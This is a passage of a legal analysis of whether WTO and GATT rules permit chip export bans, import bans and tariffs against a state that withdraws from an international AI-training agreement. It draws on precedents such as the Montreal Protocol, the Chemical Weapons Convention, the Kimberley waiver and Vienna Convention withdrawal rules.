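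Members could probably extend the ban to stop evasion. One of the Russian measures in the Ukrainian case was meant to stop traders from evading Russia's ban on food imports. The WTO panel accepted it because the food ban was a response to sanctions that arose from the same emergency. By the same reasoning, members could restrict sales to a third country whose traders were reselling chips to the leaving state. That country might have its own complaint under GATT, but Article XXI can excuse a breach of its rights too.

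Whether the security exception covers the AI import ban depends on the product and the type of emergency. During a military crisis, a government could reasonably fear that the leaving state would use software in cars, phones or power equipment to spy on it or cause damage. Even a fridge connected to the internet might give an attacker a way into a network. If the emergency were about a superintelligence project, the link between consumer products and the danger would be as weak as it is under Article XX.

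The punitive tariff can protect members only by pressuring the leaving state's government or reducing the money it can spend. That might be enough in a near-war, since governments commonly use economic sanctions at such times and the 2019 panel accepted restrictions on a very wide range of goods. But Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen argue that the panel's reasoning about plausibility was circular, and that economic analysis supports a stricter assessment. If a later panel asked how each measure was supposed to improve security, the tariff would be much harder to defend than the chip ban. The panel could also more easily suspect a commercial motive, because the tariff would raise revenue for the members.

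The tariff could even weaken the claim that there was an emergency. Importers who pay the 25% duty can keep trading with the leaving state, and a panel might doubt that relations had broken down if the members were still buying that state's steel, clothes and furniture.

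## Earlier treaties that restrict trade with non-parties

The Montreal Protocol bans its members from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with non-parties. Other agreements restrict trade with non-parties in chemical weapons ingredients, hazardous waste, endangered wildlife and rough diamonds. No GATT or WTO panel has ruled on any of these restrictions. Defenders of the chip export ban could argue that WTO members have come to accept such clauses as lawful. The leaving state could reply that so many states joined these treaties that few were left outside to bring a complaint.

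### The Montreal Protocol's bans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in fridges and aerosol cans. They also destroy ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set shrinking limits on CFCs and some related chemicals. Producers could have escaped those limits by moving to a country outside the treaty and exporting from there, so the negotiators added restrictions on trade with non-parties. The current text, in UNEP's *Article 4* (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme), covers four kinds of trade:

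- **The chemicals themselves.** For the first group of chemicals, members have had to ban imports from non-parties since 1990 and exports to them since 1993. Later amendments added more groups, each with its own dates.
- **Products that contain them.** Members draw up a list, which includes fridges and air conditioners, and ban imports of those products from non-parties. A member that formally objects to the list need not apply it.
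- **Products made with them but not containing them.** Members had to decide by 1994 whether a ban was feasible.
- **Technology and finance.** Members discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and give no new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce them.

UNEP's *Article 4* was less strict on exports when it was adopted in 1987. It required only developing-country members to stop selling to non-parties in 1993.

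Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with CFCs that left no trace in the finished product, so customs officers could not have enforced a ban on products made with them. In 1993 the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided that such a ban was not feasible. The proposal by Trager and colleagues to refuse goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified states would face the same difficulty, because an inspector may be able to find an AI model installed in a car but not detect whether AI helped to design the car.

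Paragraph 8 exempts a non-party if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the limits and the trade rules, and it has submitted data to show this. UNEP lists a 1992 decision by the members applying the paragraph to Colombia, as well as later decisions on other non-parties. Colombia joined the protocol in December 1993.

Under paragraph 9, a member that rejects an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals that the amendment controls. According to a note by Britain's Global Atmosphere Division, members that neither ratified the 1990 London Amendment nor supplied the required data by the deadline would face a ban on trade in carbon tetrachloride and other newly controlled chemicals. An AI agreement could apply the same rule when it lowered its cap on training. A state that accepted only the old cap would then lose access to chips, unless it kept to the new cap anyway.

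### What GATT's legal expert advised

The negotiators knew that the bans might conflict with GATT. In February 1987 a sub-group on trade met in Vienna. According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), it provisionally concluded that Article XX(b), on protecting life and health, would permit discrimination against non-parties if the measures were clearly not arbitrary or unjustifiable. Several experts went further and said there would be no discrimination at all if the restrictions exempted non-parties that could show they complied.

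Two months later, in Geneva, a GATT legal expert advised the sub-group, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). The expert thought the trade article would be allowed under Article XX(b), but stressed that only GATT's members could judge this, normally after one of them complained about another. The expert also warned that a longer list of controlled goods would make a challenge more likely, for practical rather than legal reasons.

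This advice is useful to an AI agreement, but it has little legal weight. GATT's staff had no power to interpret the treaty, as the expert acknowledged, and the Appellate Body developed its tests for necessity and discrimination only years later. The practical warning applies more strongly to the AI import ban than to the chip export ban, because AI could soon be in most manufactured goods.

The expert was also commenting on an April draft that was harsher on non-parties than the final text. The draft let compliant non-parties keep exporting to members only for a fixed number of years, while the final text has no time limit and is therefore easier to defend. A panel could not infer from the advice that GATT's staff would have approved a ban with no exemption, such as the chip controls in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

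### Whether the bans brought states in

By September 2009 every member state of the United Nations had joined the protocol, and the trade bans probably contributed. The American delegation had told the Geneva session that it wanted as many members as possible and to make it unprofitable for countries to refuse their share of responsibility.

South Korea is among the better evidence that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions encouraged states to join. It had a growing CFC industry and exported large numbers of fridges, cars and electronic goods, so it had much to lose by staying out. It joined in February 1992, a year before the bans on listed products took effect. Taiwan could not join because it is not a member of the United Nations, but it followed the protocol's limits anyway, partly to avoid losing its export markets.

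It is hard to tell how far the trade bans, rather than financial aid, led most developing countries to join the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of giving up CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for financial help. South Korea did not draw on the fund, so its case is better evidence of the trade bans' effect. Industry was also developing substitutes for CFCs by then, so joining became cheaper each year.

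Members of an AI agreement would have to prove under Article XX that their trade ban contributes to the agreement's aim, and they could cite this history to show that such a ban can. However, a state might put up with a trade ban for much longer to avoid a cap on AI training than to keep using CFCs. Countries that gave up CFCs could still have fridges, but a state that accepted the cap would have no substitute for the most capable AI systems.

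### Chemical weapons

The closest security precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 members. It bans chemical weapons and sets out three schedules of chemicals that could be used to make them, each with its own rules for trade with non-parties.

Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with little civilian use. Members may transfer them only to other members, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Since April 2000, members may neither sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties nor buy from them, though they have exempted weak mixtures and consumer goods packaged for retail sale. Schedule 3 chemicals are common in industry.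 A member may export them to a non-party if that state's government certifies who will use them and for what, and promises not to pass them on.

The convention has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's paragraph 8. A non-party that had destroyed all its chemical weapons and invited inspectors in still could not buy thiodiglycol from a member, even for an ink factory. Like the chip export ban, the Schedule 2 rule depends on membership, covers a product with civilian uses, and is meant to prevent mass deaths.

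Two WTO members are subject to the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. Egypt never signed the convention, and Israel signed but has not ratified it. Neither has brought a WTO complaint in the 26 years since the ban took effect. This is some evidence that governments regard the ban as legitimate. But both countries lost little trade, and a government that sued for the right to buy mustard gas ingredients would invite questions about why it had not joined the convention.

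The ban also seems to have influenced the United States. Before the Senate voted in April 1997, the American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the convention five days before it entered into force.

The convention bans some trade with non-members, but it can also restrict trade with a member because of its conduct. After inspectors found that Syria had used chemical weapons while it was a member, the other members suspended its voting rights in 2021. In 2023 they recommended that states stop supplying it with certain precursors and equipment. Syria was not a WTO member, so these measures did not test trade law.

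### Hazardous waste and endangered species

The Basel Convention of 1989 forbids members to export hazardous waste to non-parties or import it from them. Members may still trade with a non-party under a separate agreement whose standards are no less environmentally sound than the convention's. The United States, the non-party with the most trade at stake, signed the convention but never ratified it. It has lawfully continued much of its waste trade through such agreements with Canada and other industrialised countries, and it has not challenged the ban at the WTO.

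CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, is more lenient. It requires permits for trade in listed animals and plants, and a member may accept comparable documents from a non-party if they substantially meet the convention's requirements. A parrot exporter in a non-party could keep selling to members if its government checked and documented the trade properly.

CITES also provides the only clear example of a state that left. In 1985 the treaty's governing bodies urged members to stop wildlife trade with the United Arab Emirates because it was failing to control illegal trade. The country withdrew in January 1988 and rejoined in 1990. The restrictions therefore began before it left. It could not have challenged them under GATT because it did not join GATT until 1994.

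Treaty drafters still see such clauses as an option. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* suggests that negotiators of the proposed plastics treaty consider banning all imports of covered plastic materials, products and waste from non-parties in order to prevent free-riding.

### Conflict diamonds

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone sold diamonds to buy weapons. Governments, diamond companies and campaign groups responded with the Kimberley Process, which began on 1 January 2003. Participants certify each shipment of rough diamonds and should not trade them with countries outside the scheme. The scheme is not a binding treaty, and participants give its rules legal force through their own legislation (Feichtner 2008, *The Waiver Power of the WTO*). A country whose controls fall below the minimum requirements can lose its place in the scheme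 and become subject to the trade ban.

Most legal commentators thought that GATT's exceptions already covered the Kimberley Process ban on trading diamonds with non-participants. Feichtner was less sure, because a peaceful country outside the scheme had no way to show, for example through its own certificates, that its diamonds had not financed a war. The main reason for cutting off such a country was to make it join, and Article XX does not recognise full membership of a scheme as a purpose in itself. A ban on trading chips with countries outside an AI agreement would have the same weakness if it depended only on membership.

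Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone asked for a waiver in November 2002 to remove the doubt. A waiver is a decision by WTO members to suspend an obligation for a stated purpose and period. The WTO's General Council, on which all members sit, granted it on 15 May 2003 and backdated it to the start of the scheme. The waiver suspended Articles I, XI and XIII of GATT, the same three that the chip export ban would breach. It covered only bans on trade with non-participants, because members considered the rules among participants already lawful.

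The European Community and Switzerland believed that the bans on trade with outsiders were lawful too, but they still asked for the waiver to cover them. To accommodate this view, the waiver's preamble said that members granted it for legal certainty, without prejudging whether the bans complied with WTO law. The White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003) shows that the American law on conflict diamonds could take effect only once the president certified that a WTO waiver or a binding Security Council decision was in force.

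Members renewed the waiver in 2006, 2012 and 2018. The 2018 renewal ran to the end of 2024, and Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) lists a further extension among the items for decision that December.

In July 2004 the Kimberley Process removed the Republic of the Congo, a WTO member that could not account for the origin of the diamonds it was exporting. Participants stopped trading rough diamonds with it until 2007. The waiver covered this ban automatically because it refers to "non-Participants" without naming them. A similarly worded waiver for an AI agreement would cover trade measures against a state that left years after the waiver was granted.

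A waiver for trade bans on non-participants would not cover a ban on a state that is still in the agreement. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia used the Kimberley Process's consensus rule to block discussion of the war's effect on the diamond trade. EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2024), a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service, says that the EU and the G7 responded with their own ban on Russian diamonds. Because Russia is still a participant, the waiver does not cover that ban, and the EU and G7 members would probably have to rely on the security exception. Members of an AI agreement would have the same problem if one of them broke the limits and the others could not agree to suspend that member.

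### How members grant a waiver

The WTO's founding agreement allows waivers in "exceptional circumstances". Feichtner found that members had never defined this phrase and that it had not limited what they could waive. Many waivers are routine. The largest group lets members apply new customs classifications before updating their tariff schedules. An AI agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe would easily meet such a loose standard.

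The procedure for obtaining a GATT waiver is more demanding. A government first submits its request to the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods. Members then have up to 90 days to seek consensus, which exists if no member present at the meeting formally objects (Naidu 2026, *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*). If they fail, three-quarters of the members can grant the waiver. The waiver must state the circumstances that justify it, its terms and its expiry date. If it lasts more than a year, members review it annually.

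Under the old GATT, members routinely voted on waivers. They stopped when the WTO replaced it, and Feichtner reports that they had since granted waivers only by consensus. In November 1995, the General Council agreed on a statement that keeps voting as a fallback and lets any member request a vote.

Members of an AI agreement would have to word their waiver request carefully, because the Appellate Body reads waivers narrowly. A copy of the Kimberley waiver would protect the chip export ban but not the punitive tariff, which also breaches Article II. Even if the ban complied with the waiver's terms, a member that lost trade benefits could still ask for consultations, take the matter to the General Council or start a WTO dispute, as the Kimberley waiver allows.

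### Whether a leaving state could block a waiver

As long as members insist on consensus, the leaving state could block a waiver alone by sending a delegate to object. Single members have done this on other subjects. In December 2002 the United States held up a waiver to help poor countries import cheap medicines, because it wanted a narrower list of diseases. Members adopted the same text in August 2003, after adding a statement by the chairman on how they would use the waiver. The leaving state might drop its objection in return for a concession, such as a supply of chips for hospitals.

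More recently, one member repeatedly prevented the WTO from adopting an agreement on investment, and South Africa and Türkiye later joined that member in opposing it, as Van den Bossche describes in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making*. The agreement's supporters had no alternative because adopting it legally requires consensus, whereas supporters of an AI waiver could call a vote.

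A waiver would need 125 votes, as many as the United States needs for its reading of Article XXI. The threshold is a share of all members, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. The waiver would fail if the leaving state and 41 others did not support it. Some of those 41 might sympathise with the AI agreement but dislike the method. Naidu lists the African Group, the least developed countries and India among those defending consensus in the current reform talks, and many of them would see a vote on a controversial waiver as a dangerous precedent. Australia, however, argues that voting is already a lawful fallback.

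The founding members could avoid most of this by requesting the waiver when they sign the agreement. A state that later leaves would then probably be among the sponsors, and the waiver would already cover trade measures against it when it withdrew. It could complain at every annual review, but it could not end the waiver early by itself, because that would require a new decision by WTO members. States that never joined could still object at the start, so the sponsors might need to offer them something, such as an exemption for non-parties that comply with the agreement.

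The leaving state's best opportunity to object would come when the waiver expired, because an extension needs the same approval as the original. The last three terms of the Kimberley waiver were about six years each. At that rate, an agreement meant to last 30 years would need four renewals, and a hostile state could object to any of them. Longer terms are possible, as Global Affairs Canada lists a waiver on medicine patents in the poorest countries that runs from November 2015 to January 2033. The sponsors of an AI waiver could ask for 20 years, though other members might hesitate to suspend their rights for that long over a technology that changes so quickly.

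### Acceptance or a shortage of complainants

The five agreements differ in whom they exclude and in how they treat an outsider that meets their standards.

| Agreement | Trade with outsiders that it restricts | Exemption for a compliant outsider | Application to a state that had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-destroying chemicals in both directions; imports of listed products | Yes, if the members find it in full compliance | None; no state has left |
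| Chemical Weapons Convention | Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals in both directions; Schedule 3 exports without an end-use certificate | No | None; no state has left |
| Basel Convention | Hazardous and certain other waste in both directions | Yes, through a separate agreement with equivalent standards | None; no state has left |
| CITES | Listed species without adequate documents | Yes, if its documents are comparable | United Arab Emirates, 1988–90, before it joined GATT |
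| Kimberley Process | Rough diamonds in both directions | No | Republic of the Congo, 2004–07, after the scheme removed it; covered by the WTO waiver |

WTO members arguably accept such bans as lawful. Nearly all of them belong to the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and have therefore promised to apply those treaties' bans on trade with non-parties. Governments would probably not have made these promises, and kept them for decades, if they thought each refused shipment breached GATT. Egypt, Israel and the United States each had standing to complain about at least one such ban and did not.

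But the same governments have avoided saying that the bans are lawful. When trade ministers launched the Doha round in 2001, they agreed to discuss how WTO rules relate to trade obligations in environmental treaties. The mandate, which Feichtner reproduces, covered only how WTO rules apply among a treaty's parties, and it required that the talks not prejudice the WTO rights of any member outside the treaty. The ministers thus left out whether parties may restrict trade with non-parties, the question that matters most to a state that leaves. New Zealand submitted a list of trade measures in such treaties but added that listing a measure did not indicate whether New Zealand thought the mandate covered it. The talks ended without a result.

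The Kimberley waiver also suggests that WTO members had not agreed that a treaty or scheme may cut off trade with outsiders. If they had, its sponsors would not have needed a waiver. Under its preamble, no one can treat the waiver as either an admission that the bans were illegal or an agreement that they were lawful.

The absence of complaints is also easy to explain even if no state accepted the bans. Every state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Before that, it exempted non-parties that complied with its rules, and these would have had the strongest legal case. Basel and CITES also gave compliant non-parties a way to trade. Of the two agreements with no such exemption, one covered a short list of chemicals, and the other covered one kind of gemstone and had a waiver. The record therefore supports a ban with an exemption fairly well, but it is much less informative about a ban that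 applies to every non-party.

A state cut off from AI chips would have far more reason to sue than Egypt had over thiodiglycol. Chips are among the most valuable goods in world trade, and the state would probably regard AI as essential to its economy and armed forces. As a former member, it would also know how the agreement had worked in practice, including any member's breaches that the others had overlooked.

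None of these agreements imposes duties on a non-party's unrelated goods, such as shoes, so they do not support the punitive tariff. They restrict trade only in the dangerous or protected item, products that contain it, or the technology for making it.

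## Consent, withdrawal and countermeasures in treaty law

A waiver depends on the support of other WTO members, so the founders of an AI agreement might prefer to rely on the leaving state's own consent, given in advance. Each party would accept in the treaty that the others may cut off trade with it if it withdraws. This would work only if the consent still bound the state after it withdrew and a WTO panel gave effect to a promise made in another treaty.

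### Which treaty applies after withdrawal

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the general rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state unless that state consents. A state that never joined the AI agreement therefore keeps all its GATT rights, whatever the agreement provides about outsiders.

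The position of a former member is less simple, because it once consented. Article 30 covers successive treaties on the same subject. Suppose that Japan and the leaving state, both WTO members since 1995, join the AI agreement in 2028. While both states belong to both treaties, GATT, as the earlier treaty, applies between them only where it is compatible with the AI agreement. A clause in the AI agreement that allowed a chip ban would then, in principle, override GATT. If the leaving state withdraws in 2032, GATT is the only one of the two treaties it still shares with Japan, so GATT governs their relations under Article 30. Unless the AI agreement provides otherwise, the former member's consent therefore lapses on withdrawal, which is when the remaining members would want to rely on it.

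Article 70 of the convention leads to the same result. Withdrawal releases a state from any further duty to perform the treaty, but it does not undo rights or legal situations already created through the treaty's execution. If the leaving state had handed over chips in 2030 as the agreement required, it could not demand them back in 2032. Members could argue that its consent to future trade measures is such a legal situation, but no member would have imposed any such measure before it left.

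The drafters can avoid this problem because Article 70 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides". The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects foreign investment in energy and continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Italy left the treaty in January 2016, and investors could still bring claims against it afterwards. An AI agreement could similarly keep a state bound by a promise about trade after it withdraws.

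### The draft treaty's exit terms

Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues gives the agreement unlimited duration. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula common in arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help the other parties certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes handing over or permanently disabling its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of AI chips above the agreement's size limit. The limit is equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses.

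A former member also remains exposed to the sabotage and military action that Article XII allows if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence. But Article XV does not mention trade, and Article XII mentions it but contains no consent to trade restrictions. Only parties make Article XII's promise not to answer sabotage or military action with reprisals or sanctions. A state that withdrew would have agreed to give up its chips, but not its right to bring a WTO complaint when others refused to sell it new ones. Members could cite the commentary by Scher and colleagues, which says that a withdrawing state forgoes the right to AI infrastructure, but a panel would be unlikely to infer a surrender of WTO rights from a commentary when the treaty itself contains none.

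Finke recommends an easier exit. The agreement would last five years, the parties could then extend it by two years, and any of them could leave earlier on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which an outsider has bought enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would want to be free to respond before the outsider overtook them. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites.

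The length of notice affects trade because a departing state keeps a member's access to chips until its notice expires. Under the draft treaty, the state would gain little by stockpiling chips because it would have to surrender the large clusters it had built. Finke's terms don't require a state to give up hardware, so it could buy chips for four months and keep them all. Members would therefore have a stronger reason to stop sales as soon as they received notice, even though the state would still be a party and entitled to equal treatment under the agreement.

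Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that lacks such a clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state that announced its departure would remain bound and would still breach the agreement by exceeding the cap on training. It could plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, and Finke gives the likely example of an outsider gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members.

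Even a clear withdrawal clause may not prevent a dispute about whether a state has left. Finke notes that the United States and others do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The words "if it decides" in Article XV leave the judgment about extraordinary events largely to the withdrawing state. The other parties could credibly challenge the withdrawal only if that state's reasons plainly had nothing to do with AI.

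Scher and colleagues also suggest ways to make withdrawal harder that depend less on trade law. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's chips permanently, or the parties could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

### A promise to accept trade measures

A clause written to deal with the WTO problem might read:

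> If a party withdraws, the other parties may stop selling it AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The withdrawing party will not challenge these restrictions under the WTO's dispute settlement rules. This article binds it for 20 years after it withdraws.

The clause's first sentence consents to a particular measure. Under the general law of state responsibility, an act does not wrong a state that has validly consented to it. The second sentence gives up a remedy, and the third keeps both promises binding after withdrawal under Article 70. The clause would not cover the punitive tariff, but if it referred more vaguely to "economic measures", states could dispute whether it did.

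The leaving state might claim that it never freely consented. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that a state concluded because of an unlawful threat or use of force. Economic pressure alone does not void a treaty. But the draft treaty openly contemplates military action against outsiders that pursue superintelligence, and a state that joined soon after such a threat could argue that it signed to avoid attack. Members would have to show that they had made no such threat or that the force they threatened would have been lawful.

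The clause also binds only the states that accept it. If members adopted the AI import ban, the leaving state's promise would not stop South Korea from complaining about the ban's effect on South Korean cars. The chip export ban is easier to cover by consent because most of its direct effect falls on the leaving state.

### Guatemala's promise to Peru

The closest WTO ruling on such a promise is *Peru – Agricultural Products* (2015). Under its Price Range System, Peru charged extra duties on certain farm goods when world prices fell. In a free trade agreement signed in 2011, Guatemala accepted that Peru "may maintain" the system, and another clause gave the agreement priority over WTO rules in case of conflict. Yet Guatemala challenged the system at the WTO in 2013. *Waiving WTO Rights in an FTA?* (2014), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, says this reversal raises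 fascinating questions about how WTO and other agreements relate.

The Appellate Body ruled for Guatemala. Peru had argued that Guatemala was acting in bad faith by suing over something it had accepted. The Appellate Body replied that a member gives up its right to bring a dispute only if it does so clearly, and that Guatemala had not. Their agreement let a complainant choose to bring its case to the WTO.

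Peru also asked the Appellate Body to interpret WTO rules in the light of its agreement with Guatemala. Under one of those rules, members "shall not maintain" certain kinds of import duty, and Peru's reading would have changed this to "may maintain" for Peru and Guatemala alone. The Appellate Body held that the purpose of interpretation is to find the common intention of all WTO members, so the same words cannot have the opposite meaning for two of them.

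Finally, Peru argued that the two countries had changed their WTO obligations between themselves. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention lets some parties to a multilateral treaty do this if the treaty permits it, or if the treaty does not prohibit it and the change neither affects the other parties' rights nor undermines the treaty's purpose. The Appellate Body held that the WTO's own provisions on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements prevail over Article 41. *Peru--Agricultural Products* (2015), another post on the same blog, supports the same result for a different reason. It argues that the WTO's amendment rules implicitly prohibit other ways of changing the treaty, so the conditions of Article 41 are not met.

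An AI agreement could avoid several of Peru's difficulties. Peru's agreement was not in force because Peru had not ratified it. The text was also ambiguous, because it confirmed both countries' existing WTO rights but also gave the agreement priority over them. The Appellate Body discussed Article 41 only after pointing out this ambiguity, and a later panel could treat its remarks on that article as unnecessary to the decision. But those remarks apply equally to a treaty that is clear and in force. The exception for regional trade agreements would not help either, since it covers free trade areas and customs unions, whose purpose is to remove barriers between their members.

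The promise not to sue is more likely to hold up than the consent to the ban. The Appellate Body left open the possibility that members could give up the right to start a dispute by some means other than a settlement of that dispute. But it judged good faith by what members do within the WTO's dispute procedures, and it noted that a settlement must be consistent with WTO rules. A promise to tolerate a breach for 20 years may not be. Members routinely settle existing disputes, as Guatemala and Peru eventually did. The docket in the WTO Center's *Peru — Additional Duty on Imports of Certain Agricultural Products* includes a notice of a mutually agreed solution, dated April 2025. But no panel has yet dismissed a complaint because of a promise made years earlier in a separate security treaty.

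If a panel ignored the clause, the leaving state would still have broken its promise not to sue. Members could pursue that claim before another tribunal if the AI agreement gave one jurisdiction that survived withdrawal. The leaving state might then lose before that tribunal even if it had won at the WTO over the same chips.

### The case for a defence outside WTO law

*Peru--Agricultural Products* notes that the ruling seems to reject an important argument by the trade-law scholar Joost Pauwelyn and others. Pauwelyn distinguishes the claims a panel may hear from the law it may apply in deciding them. A complainant can bring only WTO claims, but on this view the defending government may answer them with any rule of international law that binds both sides. Similarly, a court hearing a claim for unpaid rent can consider a separate agreement in which the landlord gave up the rent.

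Pauwelyn also regards most WTO obligations as bundles of promises between pairs of members. If Japan refuses to sell chips to the leaving state, it denies trade to that state but has little effect on other members, such as Brazil. Japan and the leaving state should therefore be free to release each other from their promises, as long as no one else is harmed. This argument supports the chip export ban better than the AI import ban, which would harm manufacturers in other countries.

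The main textual obstacle to Pauwelyn's view is the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU), which provides that rulings cannot add to or diminish members' rights and obligations. His supporters can reply that the two states reduced those rights themselves, and the panel would only be recognising what they had done. That is a fair answer, but in practice a powerful member could still press weaker ones to sign away their WTO rights one at a time, and the other members would not get the vote they have on a waiver.

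Shaffer and Winters (2017), in *FTA Law in WTO Dispute Settlement*, point to an imbalance in the WTO, where members could rarely agree on new rules but Appellate Body reports took effect almost automatically. Recognising agreements between smaller groups of members would have let governments adjust their obligations without waiting for everyone. The Appellate Body no longer issues reports, but members still find it just as hard to agree on rules. A panel hearing a dispute over chips could be persuaded by the scholarly case for recognising such agreements, but it would more probably follow the 2015 ruling, partly because it would then not have to interpret an AI treaty.

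### Using the AI agreement to interpret GATT

Members might ask a panel to read GATT's exceptions in light of the AI agreement. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to take into account relevant rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". The WTO panel in *EC – Biotech* (2006) had to decide who "the parties" are.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the European Communities was delaying approvals of genetically modified crops. The European Communities wanted the panel to consider the Convention on Biological Diversity and its Biosafety Protocol, which deals with trade in modified organisms. The United States had not ratified the convention, and none of the three complainants was a party to the protocol. The panel held that "the parties" means the parties to the treaty being interpreted, which for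 a WTO agreement means all WTO members. It did not see why a sovereign state would accept a rule that let treaties it had "decided not to accept" affect the meaning of one it had joined.

*New Jewels Buried in 1000+ Pages GMO report* (2006) points out that no panel had directly confronted this question before, and that under the panel's answer even a treaty binding both sides of a dispute does not qualify. An AI agreement would qualify only if every WTO member joined it, and would stop qualifying as soon as one left. This test is very strict, since hardly any two treaties have the same membership. The panel left open what should happen if both sides of a dispute belonged to the other treaty and both wanted it considered, and the Appellate Body later avoided defining "the parties" in the Peruvian case. Neither of these open questions helps much against a leaving state, which has rejected the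 treaty and would oppose any reference to it.

The Biotech panel did allow panels to consult other treaties as they would a dictionary, to find the ordinary meaning of a word, even if those treaties do not bind every party to the dispute. The Appellate Body had used environmental conventions this way in *US – Shrimp* to interpret "natural resources". An AI agreement could help a panel understand what governments mean by an international emergency, but the panel may also decide that the agreement is not informative.

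The agreement could be more useful as evidence. In Article XII of the draft, the parties recognise that the development of superintelligence anywhere on earth would threaten all of them. A state that had signed this statement would find it awkward to tell a panel later that the danger did not exist. It could argue that the science had changed, but it would have to present the new findings.

The drafters of an AI agreement should take care with any sentence that preserves rights under existing treaties, because it could defeat the consent clause. Negotiators often add such wording to reassure trade ministries, and in the Biotech case Canada pointed out that the Biosafety Protocol disclaims any change to its parties' rights under existing agreements. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when a treaty specifies that it is subject to an earlier one, the earlier treaty prevails.

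### Countermeasures and breaches before exit

If the consent argument fails, members might argue that the leaving state's conduct entitles them to depart from GATT. Under customary law, a state injured by another's unlawful act may take countermeasures, which means suspending an obligation it owes to the responsible state to make that state stop and repair the damage. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its response must be temporary, proportionate to the injury and directed only at the responsible state.

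Countermeasures are allowed only in response to an unlawful act, so a lawful withdrawal gives no ground for them. Members may respond in unfriendly ways that break no obligation, such as ending joint research projects. They need to justify the chip export ban as a countermeasure because GATT forbids such bans. The table applies the draft treaty's exit terms to four cases.

| What the leaving state does | Breach of the AI agreement | Ground for countermeasures |
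|---|---|---|
| Gives 12 months' notice, surrenders its large chip clusters and leaves | No | No |
| Announces that it is leaving at once and ignores the notice period | Yes | Yes |
| Gives notice but keeps its clusters when it leaves | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves lawfully and exceeds the training cap two years later | No, unless the cap continues to bind former members | Not under the agreement |

A state that leaves the agreement remains responsible for any breach it committed while it was a party. If it kept clusters that it should have surrendered, it would still owe reparation, which could mean surrendering them now. Members could maintain a chip ban until it did so. Every member could probably respond, including one that had suffered no particular loss. The International Law Commission used disarmament treaties as an example of agreements under which one party's breach injures all the others,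 because each party accepts limits in return for the others doing the same.

In the last case, members might rely instead on every state's general duty to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other countries. Before any harm had occurred, and while experts disagreed about the danger, they would have to show that the state was neglecting this duty.

Proportionality would rule out many uses of the punitive tariff. A 25% duty on everything the leaving state exports would be hard to defend if inspectors had found one undeclared cluster slightly above the limit. The AI import ban has a different problem, because a countermeasure excuses only the breach of an obligation owed to the wrongdoer and so could not excuse the harm to South Korean carmakers.

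WTO members may not take unilateral countermeasures against breaches of WTO law. Article 23 of the DSU requires them to use the organisation's procedures, which Ventouratou's *The Law on State Responsibility and the World Trade Organization* describes as the exclusive route to relief for WTO disputes. Members therefore could not decide for themselves that the leaving state's subsidies were illegal and impose a chip ban in response, nor could the leaving state answer an illegal chip ban by cutting off minerals in breach of GATT.

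Lawyers disagree about whether a countermeasure for a wrong outside trade, such as a breach of the AI agreement, can excuse a breach of WTO law. Those who accept this defense point out that Article 23 covers only WTO breaches. States normally keep their rights under customary law unless they agree to give them up, and the WTO agreements do not mention countermeasures for other wrongs. If members had given up the right to take such countermeasures, more than 160 governments would have lost one of the few peaceful ways to enforce other treaties, or even the ban on genocide.

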